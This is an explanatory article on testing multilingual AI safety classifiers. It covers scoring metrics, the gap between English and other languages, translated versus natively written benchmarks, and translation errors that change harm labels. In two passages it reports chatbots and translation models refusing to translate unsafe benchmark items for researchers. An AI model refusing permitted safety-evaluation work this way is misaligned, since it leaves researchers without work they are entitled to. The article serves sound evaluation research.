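# Machine-translated and natively written harmful text as test data for safety classifiers

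## Safety classifiers, their test sets and the gap between English and other languages

A safety classifier is a model that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or harmful. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check what users write, what the chatbot writes back, or often both. Developers have trained and tested most safety classifiers in English. A developer who wants to know how a classifier will do in Thai or Swahili needs test text in that language, and usually gets it by translating an English test set. The developer then uses the scores to predict how the classifier will treat text that Thai or Swahili speakers write themselves. It is unclear whether these predictions are accurate, and there are reasons to expect that the scores could be either too high or too low.

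### From text to score to verdict

*HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes an input classifier, which scores the user's prompt before the chatbot receives it. The application then allows, blocks or logs the prompt, or passes it to a person for review. The classifier and the chatbot are separate models, so a developer can retune or replace either one alone.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) built the output classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* to read the prompt and the reply together, because the same agreeable opening line can be harmless after one question and harmful after another. The classifier labels only the reply. A polite refusal of a harmful prompt is a safe reply, so the prompt and reply in one conversation can have different labels. Results on prompts and results on replies are therefore separate measurements, even when they come from the same conversations.

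Most classifiers produce a number before they produce a label. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give their model a text together with a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the content is harmful. The model computes one raw value for the answer "yes" and one for "no", and the score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. A threshold, here 0.5, turns the score into a verdict. Lowering it catches more harmful text and also flags more harmless text.

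A threshold of 0.5 is conventional but sometimes a poor choice. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and found that two common ones, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, did best at a threshold of about 0.1. The threshold also affects comparisons between languages. Suppose a classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts as well in Burmese as in English, but gives all Burmese prompts somewhat lower scores. With the same threshold for both languages, it will miss more harmful prompts in Burmese. A lower threshold for Burmese would remove the difference.

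### How the usual measures work

A classifier can flag harmful text (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag harmless text (a false positive, FP) or pass it (a true negative, TN). The counts below follow an example in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), which uses two test sets of twenty items each.

| | 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 5 harmful, 15 harmless |
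|---|---|---|
| True positives | 6 | 3 |
| False negatives | 4 | 2 |
| False positives | 4 | 6 |
| True negatives | 6 | 9 |
| Recall = TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Precision = TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The classifier behaves identically in both columns. It catches 60% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 40% of the harmless ones. F1 nevertheless drops from 0.60 to 0.43, because the second set holds more harmless items for the classifier to get wrong and fewer harmful ones for it to get right. If π is the share of harmful items, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

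precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

so precision falls with π even when r and f stay put, and F1 falls with it.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold, so it does not depend on any one choice of threshold. It does also depend on π. A classifier that guesses at random gets an AUPRC of about 0.5 on a half-harmful set and about 0.09 on a set with one harmful item for every ten harmless ones.

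*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) adjusts precision to a reference share of harmful items, π₀, by multiplying the count of false positives by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)), where π is the test set's actual share. For the right-hand column and a reference share of one half, the factor is 1/3, so the six false positives count as two and precision returns to 0.60. Anyone comparing F1 or AUPRC across test sets with different shares of harmful items should apply this correction or compare recall and false-positive rates directly.

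The share of harmful examples has a large effect on F1 in real test sets. Lenin and colleagues tested the multilingual version of their output classifier on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, in which only 16.6% of the replies are harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged 6.1% of the harmless replies and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones. Because most replies were harmless, this produced 1,482 false positives but only 360 misses, and an F1 of 83.1 out of 100. With the same error rates on a half-harmful set, F1 would be about 93.

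One of the larger drops that Tasawong and colleagues report may also be partly due to the mix of labels. Averaged over classifiers, AUPRC was about 36 points lower on prompts asking for culturally inappropriate content than on general prompts, in both English and the regional languages. The general prompts are split evenly between harmful and harmless, but the cultural ones include many "sensitive" items that the researchers counted as harmless, and AUPRC tends to fall as the share of harmful items falls.

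In the extreme case, a test set has no harmless items, so false positives cannot occur and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on XSafety, which contains only unsafe prompts. The classifier Aegis-Defensive scored 67.6 on the English prompts and 73.1 on those in other languages. On a different set that included harmless prompts, it flagged a high share of the harmless ones in languages with little training text. Its higher score outside English on XSafety therefore probably came from a tendency to flag prompts whether or not they were harmful.

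### The language gap

The language gap is the difference between a classifier's accuracy on English text and its accuracy on text in another language. The gap can come from missed harm, false alarms or both, and F1 alone does not show which. Sangameswaran and colleagues tested the smaller version of their input classifier on a largely translated set of prompts. It flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages. Its miss rate rose much less, from 0.3% to 5.8%.

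The output classifier from the same company missed 22.2% of harmful replies in Hindi, against 4.6% in English, and its false-positive rate was 12.8% in Hindi, against 4.7% in English. Hindi speakers would meet more undetected harm from this classifier and needless blocking from the other, so a developer would have to fix the two differently.

### Why most tests start from English

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *BabelSafe* that translation is the common way to extend a safety test beyond English. Yang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate three English test sets into eight languages. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) translated seven English sets into 52 languages in *OMNIGUARD*. *AprielGuard* (2025) cites the scarcity of good multilingual test sets as the reason for machine-translating English ones.

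The first advantage of machine-translating English prompts is that their harm labels still apply if the translation keeps the meaning. Text written by native speakers needs new writers and new labels for every language. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 annotators for their benchmark, which combines corrected translations with prompts by native speakers, and found that the annotators disagreed more about culturally specific items than about generic ones.

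The second attraction of translated test sets is that every item exists in both languages, so a difference in scores cannot come from one set containing harder prompts. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used 1,220 labelled steps to test classifiers that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They translated only the user's request and left the actions and labels untouched. They also altered the spacing in a copy of each English request to measure how often verdicts changed when the meaning did not. Among nine classifiers with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed verdicts more often than spacing did, by 1.5 percentage points in French and 4.4 in Amharic. Effects of this size would be very hard to detect by comparing two unrelated sets of prompts.

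That design had an advantage over most tests because the translated request was context for the action being judged. In an ordinary test, the classifier judges the translated text itself, so reusing the original label assumes that the translation preserved the harm.

### Two opposed worries

A translator, human or machine, may soften a threat or make a specific request vague. If the text becomes harmless but keeps its "harmful" label, the test counts a miss when the classifier correctly allows it. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts in English and would catch 90% of those written by native speakers of another language. If translation has made 5% of the test prompts harmless, and the classifier allows all of those and catches 90% of the rest, measured recall falls to 85.5%. That is 4.5 points below the English result, although the classifier is equally good at catching harmful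 prompts in both languages.

Garbled wording can similarly distort the results even when the harmful intent survives translation. The classifier may miss a harmful request because it is phrased in a way no speaker of the language would write, and such a failure does not reliably predict how the classifier will behave with real users. Both problems make the translated test overstate the gap between English and other languages.

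Low scores on machine-translated test sets can come from poor translation or from a poorly trained classifier. Both problems are greatest in languages with little text to learn from. On one English test set and its machine translations, Yang and colleagues found that the F1 of Aegis-Defensive fell from 85.0 in English to 66.7 in Bengali and Swahili. Some of that drop may be due to the classifier and some to the translation, and they acknowledge that relying on Google Translate alone may have introduced inaccuracies.

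Correct translations may instead make the gap look smaller than it is. They can keep traces of English phrasing, along with names, scenarios and kinds of harm from the English source. Such text resembles the examples from which a classifier that learned about harm mainly from English was trained. The classifier may do worse on slang, allusions and local disputes that no English test set contained. Zhao and colleagues argue that translation often loses language-specific expressions and culturally grounded meanings that matter for judging safety.

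Training on translations could make this worse. Lenin and colleagues trained their multilingual classifier on about 1.06 million conversations from PolyGuardMix, which includes translated text. They tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, which comes from the same project and is also built partly from translations. They confirmed that the two datasets share no prompt–reply pair, but the test text was still produced in a similar way to the training text. They also used the classifier's failures on this test to generate further training data. Its F1 of 83.1 may therefore overstate how well it would perform on native text.

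In the same test set, mistranslated items can lower recall while familiar phrasing raises it, so a measured gap of five points is compatible with a true gap of zero or ten.

### Classifier scores and chatbot refusals

Much of the research on safety in languages other than English measures chatbots. Researchers send harmful prompts in several languages and count how often the chatbot refuses, or how often it replies unsafely. These counts differ slightly because a chatbot can answer safely without refusing, and neither measures how well a classifier identifies harmful text.

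Recent results complicate the older view that chatbots are less safe outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran 61 chatbot configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and found that 22 of them gave unsafe replies most often in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a rerun of MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe replies in high-resource and low-resource languages differed by at most one percentage point.

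Classifiers may not have closed their gap, even if chatbots have. They are often far smaller than the chatbots they protect, since they must check every message with little computation, and size appears to affect how well they handle translated text. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger used leading general models as classifiers, translation shifted their error rates by at most about one point, while the error rates of several small models shifted much more. MultiJail also contains only harmful prompts, so it cannot reveal false positives, and a refusal has no score to compare with a threshold.

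In refusal studies, a chatbot may give a harmless reply because it did not understand the question. Zhang and colleagues suspected this of the Grok models, but found it in only 2.2% of cases. Another model usually grades the replies. That grader is in effect a safety classifier, so it too may be less accurate in languages other than English. Two of the researchers compared its grades with their own on 300 replies and found substantial agreement, though they had to use Google Translate to read the replies in most of the languages.

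A refusal study can give someone testing classifiers evidence about the prompts themselves. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each prompt was in a given language than would be expected from its English version and the language's general difficulty. Native speakers found severe mistranslations among the prompts that stood out, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. A classifier test that used MultiJail would include the same faulty prompts, but their effect on the classifier's scores would have to be measured separately.

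## Choosing and collecting non-English test text

The provenance of a test item is who wrote it, in which language, and what people or software did to it afterwards. Provenance limits what a score can show. A low score on machine-translated prompts may come from bad translation, and locally written prompts have no English versions to compare them with.

### Seven kinds of test text

| Kind of text | Who chose the words | Source of the scenarios | Source of the harm labels | Main expense |
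|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | Software | Original test set | Original test set | Computing |
| Post-edited translation | Software, then a human corrector | Original test set | Original test set | Proofreaders |
| Human translation | A translator | Original test set | Original test set | Translators |
| Localised text | A translator or software, then a local editor | Original test set, with local details | Original test set, ideally rechecked locally | Local editors |
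| Written by local people in English, then translated | A translator | Local writers | Local writers and annotators, working in English | Writers and translators |
| Written directly in the language | Local writers | Local writers | Local annotators | Writers and annotators |
| Naturally occurring text | Real users | Real use | Local annotators | Searching and annotation |

Raw machine translation is cheap enough to cover dozens of languages. It also suits the narrow purpose of testing how a classifier handles text that users have machine-translated themselves. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used raw translations to test a small chatbot, and used a classifier only to grade the replies. The chatbot replied unsafely to none of the 75 English prompts and to 9.3% of the translated ones. Keeping only prompts on which two translators roughly agreed changed the rate in any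 language by at most 2.4 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring about the translations, though two translators can make the same mistake.

Chatbots are awkward to use for translating harmful text because they may refuse. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, report that ChatGPT declined to translate unsafe items for SafetyBench, an English and Chinese test set, and altered some unsafe answers. SafetyBench's developers switched to Baidu Translate.

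Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, removes many outright mistakes but tends to keep the machine's sentence structure. A human translator works from scratch but still follows the source. Both kinds of text can therefore contain translationese, the features of wording and grammar that distinguish translated text from native text even when the translation is correct. Both measure how well a classifier recognises the source set's harms in another language, but they don't test it on harms missing from that set.

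Localised text is translated text in which an editor has replaced names, institutions or scenarios with local ones. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) contains 5,799 questions adapted to the Arab world, including harmless requests with sensitive words. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs literal translations with localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It uses these pairs to study refusal signals inside chatbots, but a classifier test could use the same design to vary the content while keeping the language the same.

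Some localisation is shallow. Mustafa and Wu cite CultureGuard, whose developers replaced American Social Security numbers with Indian Aadhaar numbers but kept Western categories of harm. Deeper changes make the original labels less reliable, since an act that is illegal in one country may be legal in another.

Local people can also write prompts in English for a translator to put into the local language. This brings in local disputes and institutions, and lets a central team review everything in one language. But the wording is still translated, and writers working in English may leave out slang or insults that have no English equivalent. Comparing these prompts with prompts on the same subjects written directly in the local language could show how much the wording matters. The labels need a second check after translation.

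Text written directly in the target language tests local wording and local content together. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) describes Aya Red-teaming as having around 900 prompts in each of eight languages, with harms specific to each region.

Only naturally occurring text, meaning native text from real posts or chat logs, shows what people write. It can differ from a translated set in subject as well as style. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared real multilingual chats with an English safety set that they had translated for training. The two most common kinds of harm were sex crimes and sexual content in the chats, but non-violent crimes and hate in the English set. Even a perfectly translated test could therefore give a misleading overall score because it has the wrong mix of harms. The source of natural text also has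 to match the classifier's job. Hateful tweets are useful for testing a classifier that moderates posts, but they are a weak test of how well it recognises a request for help with a crime.

### How four well-known sets came about

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail from 315 English prompts. They took 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from conversations in which Anthropic's testers tried to provoke harmful replies. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Other native speakers checked a random subset, with a target pass rate above 97%.

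The set's weak point is its English labels. Deng and colleagues selected Anthropic conversations rated harmful, then kept only the first sentence of each. The harm in a conversation may come later, which could explain why Vajjala found harmless prompts in the set, such as one asking who the people getting married are. Even when these prompts are translated accurately, they carry the same wrong label in nine more languages.

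Most of XSafety, the test set in *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), was originally in Chinese. Thirteen of its 14 categories come from a Chinese benchmark and one from an English set, and each category has 200 items. The researchers used Google Translate to cover ten languages in all, and professional translators proofread the results twice, with modification rates of 15.5% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The proofreading cost 3,000 US dollars, or about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 translated items.

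Wang and colleagues removed items tied to China and asked the proofreaders to adapt any sentence that did not express harm in the target culture, so XSafety is partly localised. Comparisons with English are complicated because 2,600 of the 2,800 English items are also translations. When Yang and colleagues compared classifier scores on XSafety in English and other languages, they were mostly comparing one translation with another. If translation lowers scores, it would have lowered the English baseline too, and the gap between English and the other languages would look smaller than it is.

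MultiJail and XSafety were meant for testing chatbots' replies, so Kumar and colleagues had to add safety labels before scoring classifiers on them. Their own set, PolyGuardPrompts, is for testing classifiers. GPT-4o translated the test portion of an English set, WildGuardMix, into 16 other languages, and each translation kept the label of the English original. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each labelled the English text by category of harm, and a larger Llama model resolved conflicts. Llama Guard 3 was also one of the classifiers the researchers tested, so its role in the labelling may have favoured it on the category results.

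People checked only 50 items per language, about 25 from the test data and the rest from the training data. Even if all 25 test items had kept their harm labels, up to about 11% of the translations in that language could still be mislabeled, at 95% confidence. Annotators gave the translations an average quality score of 81 out of 100. Their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions almost always matched, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The same people judged both versions, which may have raised that figure somewhat. Annotators agreed with each other much less about what was harmful, at 0.46.

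*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines native, translated and transcreated text in a set of 45,000 items in 12 languages. Transcreated text is translated and adapted to the local culture. To produce it, Google Translate or a language model drafted a version, a model assessed the draft's accuracy and local fit, and a model rewrote weak drafts. Human annotators then reviewed the results, and error rates fell sharply in the two languages the researchers checked. The native text came from web forums, social media and material that native speakers helped find.

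Four language models proposed a severity level from 0 to 3 for each item, and people reviewed and revised the levels. Level 0 is for harmless prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones, so the set tests for false alarms as well as misses. On a sample of 500 items, these labels agreed closely with labels from people alone (alpha 0.89). A single LinguaSafe score for a language mixes three kinds of text, so anyone using the set to study translation would have to score each kind separately.

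### When "native" and "multilingual" hide translation

The native speakers who worked on MultiJail translated its prompts rather than writing new ones. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, criticises these translated prompts for lacking local and cultural grounding. Ning and colleagues wrongly describe MultiJail and XSafety as machine translations of English benchmarks, although people translated MultiJail and most of XSafety started in Chinese. Regional benchmarks can also contain translated text. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asia, lists possible shifts of meaning in its translated prompts among its limitations.

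The word "multilingual" usually refers to the languages a dataset covers, whether its text is translated or natively written. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the multilingual data behind two families of safety classifiers, one covering 17 languages and the other 119, relies substantially on text machine-translated from English. The 17-language family is PolyGuard. Its abstract mentions both real multilingual conversations and translations, but the roughly 430,000 real conversations are all in the training data, and all the non-English text in the test set is translated.

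The term "naturally occurring" can also mislead. Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) use it in *AraSafe* for their 12,141 Arabic prompts. The prompts are native text, but paid recruits wrote them for the project, partly on assigned topics. Mubarak and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that this controlled setting may not reflect real use. *SalamahBench* (2026), which draws on AraSafe, does not mention that the writers were paid. It calls the prompts "naturalistic user queries" and recommends them for testing models under realistic misuse.

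Mustafa and Wu classified 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026 by the provenance of their text. Of these, 27 test safety and 10 test general abilities. They counted eight benchmarks that are entirely native, two fully translated from English, two fully synthetic and 25 mixed. A mixed set can be mostly native or mostly translated, so the category gives little information about the provenance of two-thirds of the benchmarks.

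They also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on how native its data are, with 1 for a hybrid. MultiJail received a 1, although the review describes it as a translation of English prompts. AraSafe also received a 1, presumably because it comes with 12,000 synthetic prompts for training classifiers. A set of translations therefore got the same score as a benchmark whose main part is all native Arabic.

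A second coder independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks from summaries of the papers. The two coders had a kappa of 0.21 on the native-data scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more on whether the categories of harm were local (0.71). Mustafa and Wu then made the definitions more precise and applied them to all 37 benchmarks, but they report no new agreement figure. A kappa from 12 benchmarks is imprecise, but this one is low enough that the counts of native and mixed sets should be treated as rough. Reviewers would not have to guess if developers recorded the provenance of every item instead of describing the set as a whole.

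### Collecting native text

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work as costly and slow. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected hateful, abusive and neutral tweets in 15 African languages but could not find annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. They trained between 3 and 11 native speakers per language, appointed a lead for each language and paid more than the minimum wage. According to Mustafa and Wu, the project needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

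Companies in Egypt and Syria recruited 110 writers for AraSafe at 7 dollars an hour. Over three months the writers produced more than 120,000 prompts, and the researchers labelled a random tenth of them. Mustafa and Wu report that 30 Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench, about 100 each, and that the professionals who adapted RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, earned 19 to 54 dollars an hour.

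If a prompt takes three minutes to write, it costs 35 cents at AraSafe's rate, about three times what XSafety's proofreading cost per item. Only about one in ten AraSafe prompts was harmful, because most of the assigned topics were ordinary, so each harmful prompt would cost about $3.50 before labelling. If a test set is short of harmful prompts, it is cheaper to ask writers for them directly.

In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) collected 24,051 prompts in six weeks. They tested candidates' fluency and ability to tell harmful from harmless text. Those who passed attended two training sessions and joined one of four regional teams. The teams wrote harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, checked one another's work and referred disputes to a team leader. Writers could skip prompts, take breaks or withdraw, which any such project should allow.

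Writers need some guidance on topics, or they may keep returning to the same few. Mubarak and colleagues gave their writers 12 subjects, from religion to sport, with suggested tasks and example prompts. But writers may imitate examples, and a writer who has just read an English test prompt may end up translating it. It is probably safer to describe the topic in the local language, ask for a situation that could arise nearby, and avoid showing writers English test items. The list should also include local topics. Mustafa and Wu cite IndoSafety, which identifies seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism.

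Inviting people to write in dialect produces little dialect text. AraSafe's writers could use Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, or their own dialect, and an automatic tool classed 84% of the prompts as standard. Zaghouani and colleagues assigned dialects to teams, and about half of their prompts are in dialect. But they have 5,190 Syrian prompts and only 984 Algerian ones, so a quota should set a minimum for each dialect. The right quota depends on what users type, and some may well prefer the standard language when writing to a chatbot. Results are worth reporting by dialect because performance can vary. The best classifier in *ArabicDialectSafety* had an F1, averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, of 0.85 for Moroccan Arabic and at least 0.95 for each of the other varieties.

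Several local people should label each item, since the writer's intention is not enough to establish that a text is harmful. Muhammad and colleagues collected three or four labels per tweet and took the majority. Agreement between annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. The researchers also released the individual labels, so a tester can check whether a classifier's apparent mistakes are concentrated on tweets that annotators disagreed about.

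The harmless part of a test set needs as much care as the harmful part. Three of the four multilingual sets that Vajjala examined contain only prompts that are supposed to be harmful. Adding random harmless text doesn't solve this well because it is too easy to recognise. It is better to add harmless prompts that share the sensitive vocabulary of harmful ones but have a different purpose, such as asking how to protect a relative from fraud.

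### How native collection goes wrong

Local writers may not represent all speakers of a language. Of AraSafe's 110 contributors, 74 came from Egypt, 23 from Syria, and 13 from the other six countries. Both annotators were Egyptian men, who might not have understood a Sudanese or Tunisian dispute well enough to judge whether a prompt about it was harmful.

AraSafe's annotators agreed on 97% of the safe-or-harmful labels, but about 90% of the prompts are harmless, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 82% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.83, which is still good. Some categories of harm have too few prompts to estimate a classifier's recall precisely. Misinformation has 22, so if a classifier caught half of them, the margin of error on its recall would be about 21 percentage points either way.

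AfriHate has the same problem in whole languages. It contains only 150 hateful tweets in Yoruba and 147 in Zulu, compared with 3,974 in Swahili and 2,940 in Tigrinya. Muhammad and colleagues report that every test portion has at least 100 items of each class, which would leave 50 or fewer hateful Yoruba tweets for training and tuning. A classifier trained on the Yoruba data alone reached an F1 of only 6.9 out of 100 for hate, while GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, reached 53.0. The classifier's low score probably reflects the shortage of training examples more than any special difficulty of Yoruba.

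The search method also shapes the data. Muhammad and colleagues searched for tweets with hateful or abusive keywords, but in Hausa this turned up mostly neutral text, partly because some words change meaning by region. For example, "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For Twi, native speakers gathered tweets by hand, partly from public figures who often post abuse. About 95% of the resulting Twi tweets are hateful or abusive, compared with 40% in Hausa, so F1 scores for harmful text in the two languages are not directly comparable. Keyword searches also tend to miss hate expressed in words not on the list.

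Commissioned text avoids the search problem but can be too easy to classify. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, a simple statistical model using only word and letter sequences reached an average F1 of 0.93, close to the best classifier's 0.95. The harmful and harmless prompts evidently differ considerably in vocabulary, partly because the fraud, bullying and hate-speech categories have no harmless prompts, so the subject alone reveals the label. The researchers also kept the same meaning across standard and dialect versions where possible and divided the data by dialect and category, so versions of one request could have ended up in both training and test data. Scores like these may not hold for real messages, which are often vaguer and mix languages.

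Developers often use an existing classifier to find harmful text because reading everything by hand takes too long. Ning and colleagues, for example, filtered LinguaSafe's native web text with the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge. This filtering changes the difficulty of the test. If a classifier catches 60% of harmful posts in some language and the developers keep only posts that it flags, its recall on the harmful items in the test will be 100%. Other classifiers that tend to miss the same posts will also look better than they are. The bias is reversed if developers keep only the items that a model got wrong.

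Labelling a random sample of the rejected posts would show how much harm the filter had missed. Alternatively, people can do the first selection. Muhammad and colleagues had annotators pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets in eight of their languages before others labelled them. But people have biases too, and tend to pick the obvious cases. Muhammad and colleagues think this first selection contributed to the high agreement between annotators in Hausa and Zulu.

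## Finding translation errors that change the harm

A single mistranslated word may remove the harm from a prompt. In the Bengali version of MultiJail, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm up a car, but the prompt kept its "harmful" label.

### Kinds of error

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) uses the term "deviation in toxicity", taken from an earlier list of seven kinds of critical error, for translation errors that add or delete harm. The study covers only additions. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's translation system NLLB, traces additions to either a wrong choice of word or a word the system made up. It also lists wrong names, genders and numbers, and reversals of meaning, as serious errors. Dropping a "not" can turn a question about avoiding a crime into one about committing it.

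Deletions deserve at least as much attention in a safety test, because recall is calculated only from the harmful items. The table shows how each kind of error affects the label and the score.

| Error | Correct label after translation | Effect if the old label stays |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong word removes the harm | Harmless | A correct pass counts as a miss, so recall looks too low |
| A wrong word changes the kind of harm | Usually harmful, in a different category | Results by category become unreliable |
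| The wording is softer but the harm is still clear | Harmful, less severe | The item is probably harder to catch than its English version |
| The translation adds harm to a harmless item | Harmful | A correct flag counts as a false alarm |
| A refusal message replaces the translation | None, since the item is not a translation | Passing the refusal message counts as a miss |
| The text stays in English | Unchanged | The gap to English looks too small |
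| The item goes missing | None | The two languages no longer have the same items |

Zhang and colleagues give examples of the first three in MultiJail. In the Chinese version, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. In a Bengali prompt about selling drugs to children, "drugs" became "medicine", so the prompt seems to be about pharmacy rather than a crime. In another Bengali prompt, a nuclear attack on a country became letting that country build nuclear weapons. That prompt may well still count as harmful, but the harm is different.

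### When the translator refuses

Besides making mistakes, a general language model may refuse to translate harmful text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned for translation refused less often.

Refusals can also differ by language. When *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models on an ordinary translation benchmark, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 sentences (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). One model translated an English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish, but the same sentence triggered its content filter when the target was Czech. Test sets made from one English source can therefore be missing different sentences in different languages.

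Prompts missing from a translated test set are unlikely to be a random sample. If a translator refuses the most explicit prompts, the subtler ones remain, and the classifier's recall may fall for a reason unrelated to how well it handles the language. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, dropped one prompt from all six languages because Claude Opus declined to translate it into Hindi. This kept the languages comparable but removed a prompt that may have been unusually explicit.

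Most refusals and formatting failures can be repaired. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages with GPT-5-mini. In two of the sets, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed the first automatic check. They had a different model retranslate the failed items from the English, and after several rounds only four were still missing. They counted those four against coverage, which came to 99.94%.

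Automatic format checks are weak evidence that a translation has kept its meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the items they audited had passed the checks while still in English. A model judge rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as preserving the intended meaning, but the researchers caution that this does not replace confirmation by a bilingual reader.

### Relabelling, retranslating and removing items

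Suppose translation has made a share h of the "harmful" items harmless. If the classifier flags a share r of the items that are still harmful and a share f of those that no longer are, then

measured recall = (1 − h)r + hf,

which is h(r − f) below the true value. The error is largest for classifiers that are good at telling harmful text from harmless text, so it can even reverse a ranking. Take a test in which h is 10%. Classifier A catches 95% of the harmful items and flags 5% of the harmless ones, and its measured recall is 86%. Classifier B catches only 90% and flags 60% of the harmless ones, yet its measured recall is 87%. B comes out ahead because it wrongly flags prompts that the test wrongly calls harmful.

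Added harm raises the measured false-positive rate on the harmless half of the test. If translation makes 5% of the harmless items harmful, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 90% will have a measured false-positive rate of 9.25%.

Translating the item again is usually best because it keeps the item parallel to the English. If no good translation exists, the developer can relabel or remove the item. A relabelled item can be a useful harmless prompt, since it often still contains suspicious vocabulary. But it no longer matches its English version, so it should be left out of comparisons between languages. A developer who removes an item should also remove the English version and report how many items each category lost, since the test may otherwise lose most of its slang without readers noticing.

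Items softened by translation are less clear-cut. If local annotators still consider the text harmful, the label should stay, even though the text may now be harder to classify than the English original. Recording the lower severity lets a tester check how much of a drop in recall comes from such items.

### A statistical way to find suspect items

Reading every translation takes a lot of work, and Zhang and colleagues developed a method that can direct readers to the likely problems. They tested 61 chatbot configurations, using 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four levels of randomness. Each configuration answered each of MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of the ten languages, producing about 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and the researchers counted full refusals and refusals that gave only general information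 as safe, so the results measure refusals, not classifier scores.

The method comes from item response theory, which designers of school tests use to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. Here the chatbot is the student, and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability of a safe response from chatbot j to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

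where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ_j (theta), how safely the chatbot behaves in general;
- δ_jL (delta), how much more or less safely this chatbot behaves in this language than in English;
- β_i (beta), how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English;
- γ_L (gamma), how much harder the language makes prompts in general;
- τ_iL (tau), how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict;
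- α_i (alpha), how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

In English, delta, gamma and tau are zero by definition. Suppose that alpha is 2.72, the average for these prompts, and that the other terms inside the square brackets add up to 1. Raising tau from 0 to 1 then lowers the chance that the chatbot responds safely from 94% to 50%.

The model needs extra constraints to distinguish a hard language from a set of hard prompts. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts whose difficulty varied least between languages and held their tau values close to zero. They also kept the other tau values near zero unless the data strongly suggested otherwise. Including tau improved predictions on a random fifth of the data that the researchers had hidden from the model. The full model ranked a safe response above an unsafe one about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a version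 without tau.

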